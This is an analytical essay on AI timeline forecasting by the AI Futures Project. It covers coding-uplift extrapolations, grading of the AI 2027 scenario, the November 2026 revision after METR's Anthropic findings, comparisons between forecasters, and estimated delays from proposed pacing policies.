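The group had grown unhappy with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. So the group began extrapolating two more quantities. One is the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capability. The other, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

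A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a factor of 2 today, a doubling every five months of the excess over 1, and full automation at a factor of 20. The excess is the part to extrapolate because a factor of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. It is 1 today and has to reach 19, so after t months:

2^(t/5) = 19

t = 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

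Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives a sense of which ones matter.

| Input changed | Months to automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Factor today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Factor today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automation needs a factor of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

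The last row shows much of the method's appeal. People may never agree on whether automation needs a factor of 20 or 32, but the answer changes the date by less than four months.

Today's factor is the weak point, because estimates of it range from 1.04 to 4. The 4 was the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The 1.04 was the low end of a METR study. METR thought the study's results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower. Using the surveys for both inputs gives May 2027, a year earlier than his result.

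Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him basically the same date "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. But the three methods were not fully independent, because he had chosen the settings for all of them and they fed into one larger model with the same assumptions about computing power and research labour. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula used earlier for forecasters who copy one another, the three are worth one and a half independent methods. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured settings that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his uplift numbers.

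The August post also disclosed a problem with the older entries. The group's documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed no slowdown. Whether a forecast allows for one can matter a lot near a median. Suppose two forecasters both give 60% to AGI by 2030 if nothing slows it, and both see a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2030. The one who ignores slowdowns reports 60%, which puts the median before the end of 2030, while the one who allows for them reports 0.80 × 60% = 48%, which puts it later.

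Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them comparable. But if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly, because that assumption will have been wrong.

### Grading the scenario

The group also produces dates by measuring how fast real events are following the scenario in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By July the estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

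Dividing the time the scenario allows for an event by the actual pace of progress gives a new date for that event. The scenario has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves full coding automation to December 2027. The end of the scenario moves from December 2027 to May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same answer in rounder terms, late 2027 to mid-2029. At a pace of 75%, full coding automation moves to August 2027, and the date ranges from October 2027 at 70% to March 2027 at 90%.

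They didn't adopt these dates as their forecast, because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years. In August, the exercise led Kokotajlo to move his Automated Coder date one month earlier.

The overall pace depends on which predictions are included and how they are combined. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while taking the median of the individual predictions gave 84%, which would move December 2027 forward to May. The August range came from a different set of predictions, because the group had dropped some old ones about 2025, so part of the rise may not reflect faster progress. Results also varied widely between measures. In the February grading, the speed-up of AI research, the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, partly because the group had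 since lowered its estimate of the starting point.

Some predictions can't be measured by pace. The scenario predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, and the group concluded that this probably hadn't happened. Naam argues that the scenario also greatly overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can finish inside OpenAI and Google. He had little data from Anthropic, however, whose acceleration soon became the main issue.

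### November 2026: the forecast that broke

The group's next update came on 10 November, five days after METR published its investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no large, deliberate slowdown in AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028. The update also gave chances between 35% and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

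METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the excess. That makes the part due to AI:

1 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August actual progress had seemed to be behind it.

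They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
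| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods share even more evidence than the three in August. Several use Anthropic's own figures or its staff's reports, and METR's estimate came from access that Anthropic granted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the redactions covered METR's reasons for thinking that growth in training computing power couldn't explain the acceleration. It also says that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

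An uncertain measurement of 1.7 is weaker evidence than a speed-up known to be 1.7. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that the true factor is at least 1.7, and that METR would report something like its actual finding with probability 60% if the factor is that high and 10% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds go from 4:96 to 24:96, and the credence rises from 4% to 20%. That is still far below the credence the forecaster would have if they treated the factor as established, as the last method in the table roughly does. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate as low as 1.3. With the same 80% share for AI, that gives a factor of 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

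But the 4% came from the August model, and a large surprise is a reason to suspect the model as well as the measurement. The authors tried to work out what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible errors but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result.

Critics criticized the revision from both sides. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too fast. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer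 but then became less comfortable with that position. He suspects more computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration. He also points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything.

Tadepalli's second point counts strongly against the group's 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but hardly at all against its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz's complaint is also fair, at least about timing. If the lower estimate in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card had prompted a review, the group would have made a smaller revision in September and a less dramatic one in November.

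The AI Futures Project published its model on 31 December and updated it on 2 April, 16 August and 10 November, at intervals of 92, 136 and 86 days. The second interval was longer because the authors were finishing a new scenario and changing the model. They labelled the last two updates "Q2.5" and "Q3.5", openly acknowledging that the quarterly plan had slipped, though the timing of the November update was due to METR rather than the calendar.

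### Other forecasters, and one who stayed put

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back within two years. That path doesn't prove irrationality, as the earlier discussion of shifting dates explained, and it was common. In 2023 and 2024, most of the prominent people who had published more than one AGI forecast moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Metaculus users, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, and among the well-known repeat forecasters only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone in that group who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These forecasters define AGI differently, so the directions of their revisions are easier to compare than their dates.

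The forecasters probably shifted in the same direction because they were reacting to the same news, but they also talk to one another. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, the day after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose views he broadly endorsed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives Greenblatt's reasons. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. He now thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would take a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. He saw a reasonable case that the same evidence made automation by 2033 more likely, because the steady trend had become easier to trust, but he didn't think this outweighed the evidence against short timelines. A median alone would not show that the same evidence could affect the odds for 2028 and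 2033 differently.

Unlike Kokotajlo, Shane Legg kept the same date, giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in both 2011 and 2023. Keeping that date could still involve a large revision, because twelve years had passed without human-level AI. If Legg's 2011 forecast assumed the same chance each year until human-level AI arrived, it implied 4% a year. Even odds over the five years left in 2023 implied 13% a year, so his estimate of the yearly chance would have had to more than triple.

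He may instead have expected from the start that AI would arrive in a narrow period around 2028. If he had given only a 10% chance to the years before 2023, ruling those years out would have lowered his probability of AI by 2028 from 50% to 44%, and a little evidence for earlier arrival would have raised it back to 50%. His headline date is consistent with both explanations, but a full probability distribution from 2011 would distinguish them.

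### What six weeks are worth

Forecasters can use an up-to-date model to answer questions it wasn't built for. In November 2026 the group began using its modelling to estimate how much various policies would slow AI down. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping the share of computing power companies use for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

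On 30 November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. A day later, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of both waits in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The longer wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid improvement, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

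People outside the group could also run the model. On 2 December, Gould and Bostock (2026) published their own results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, finding that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of results are similar, but both come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement mainly shows that neither team made a gross error in using it. If the forecasting model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, as it apparently was in August, both sets will be wrong.

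Amodei had also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the forecasting model behind that figure slightly underestimated the delay. A forecaster whose median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was in 2027 could therefore record the announcement and keep her existing date.
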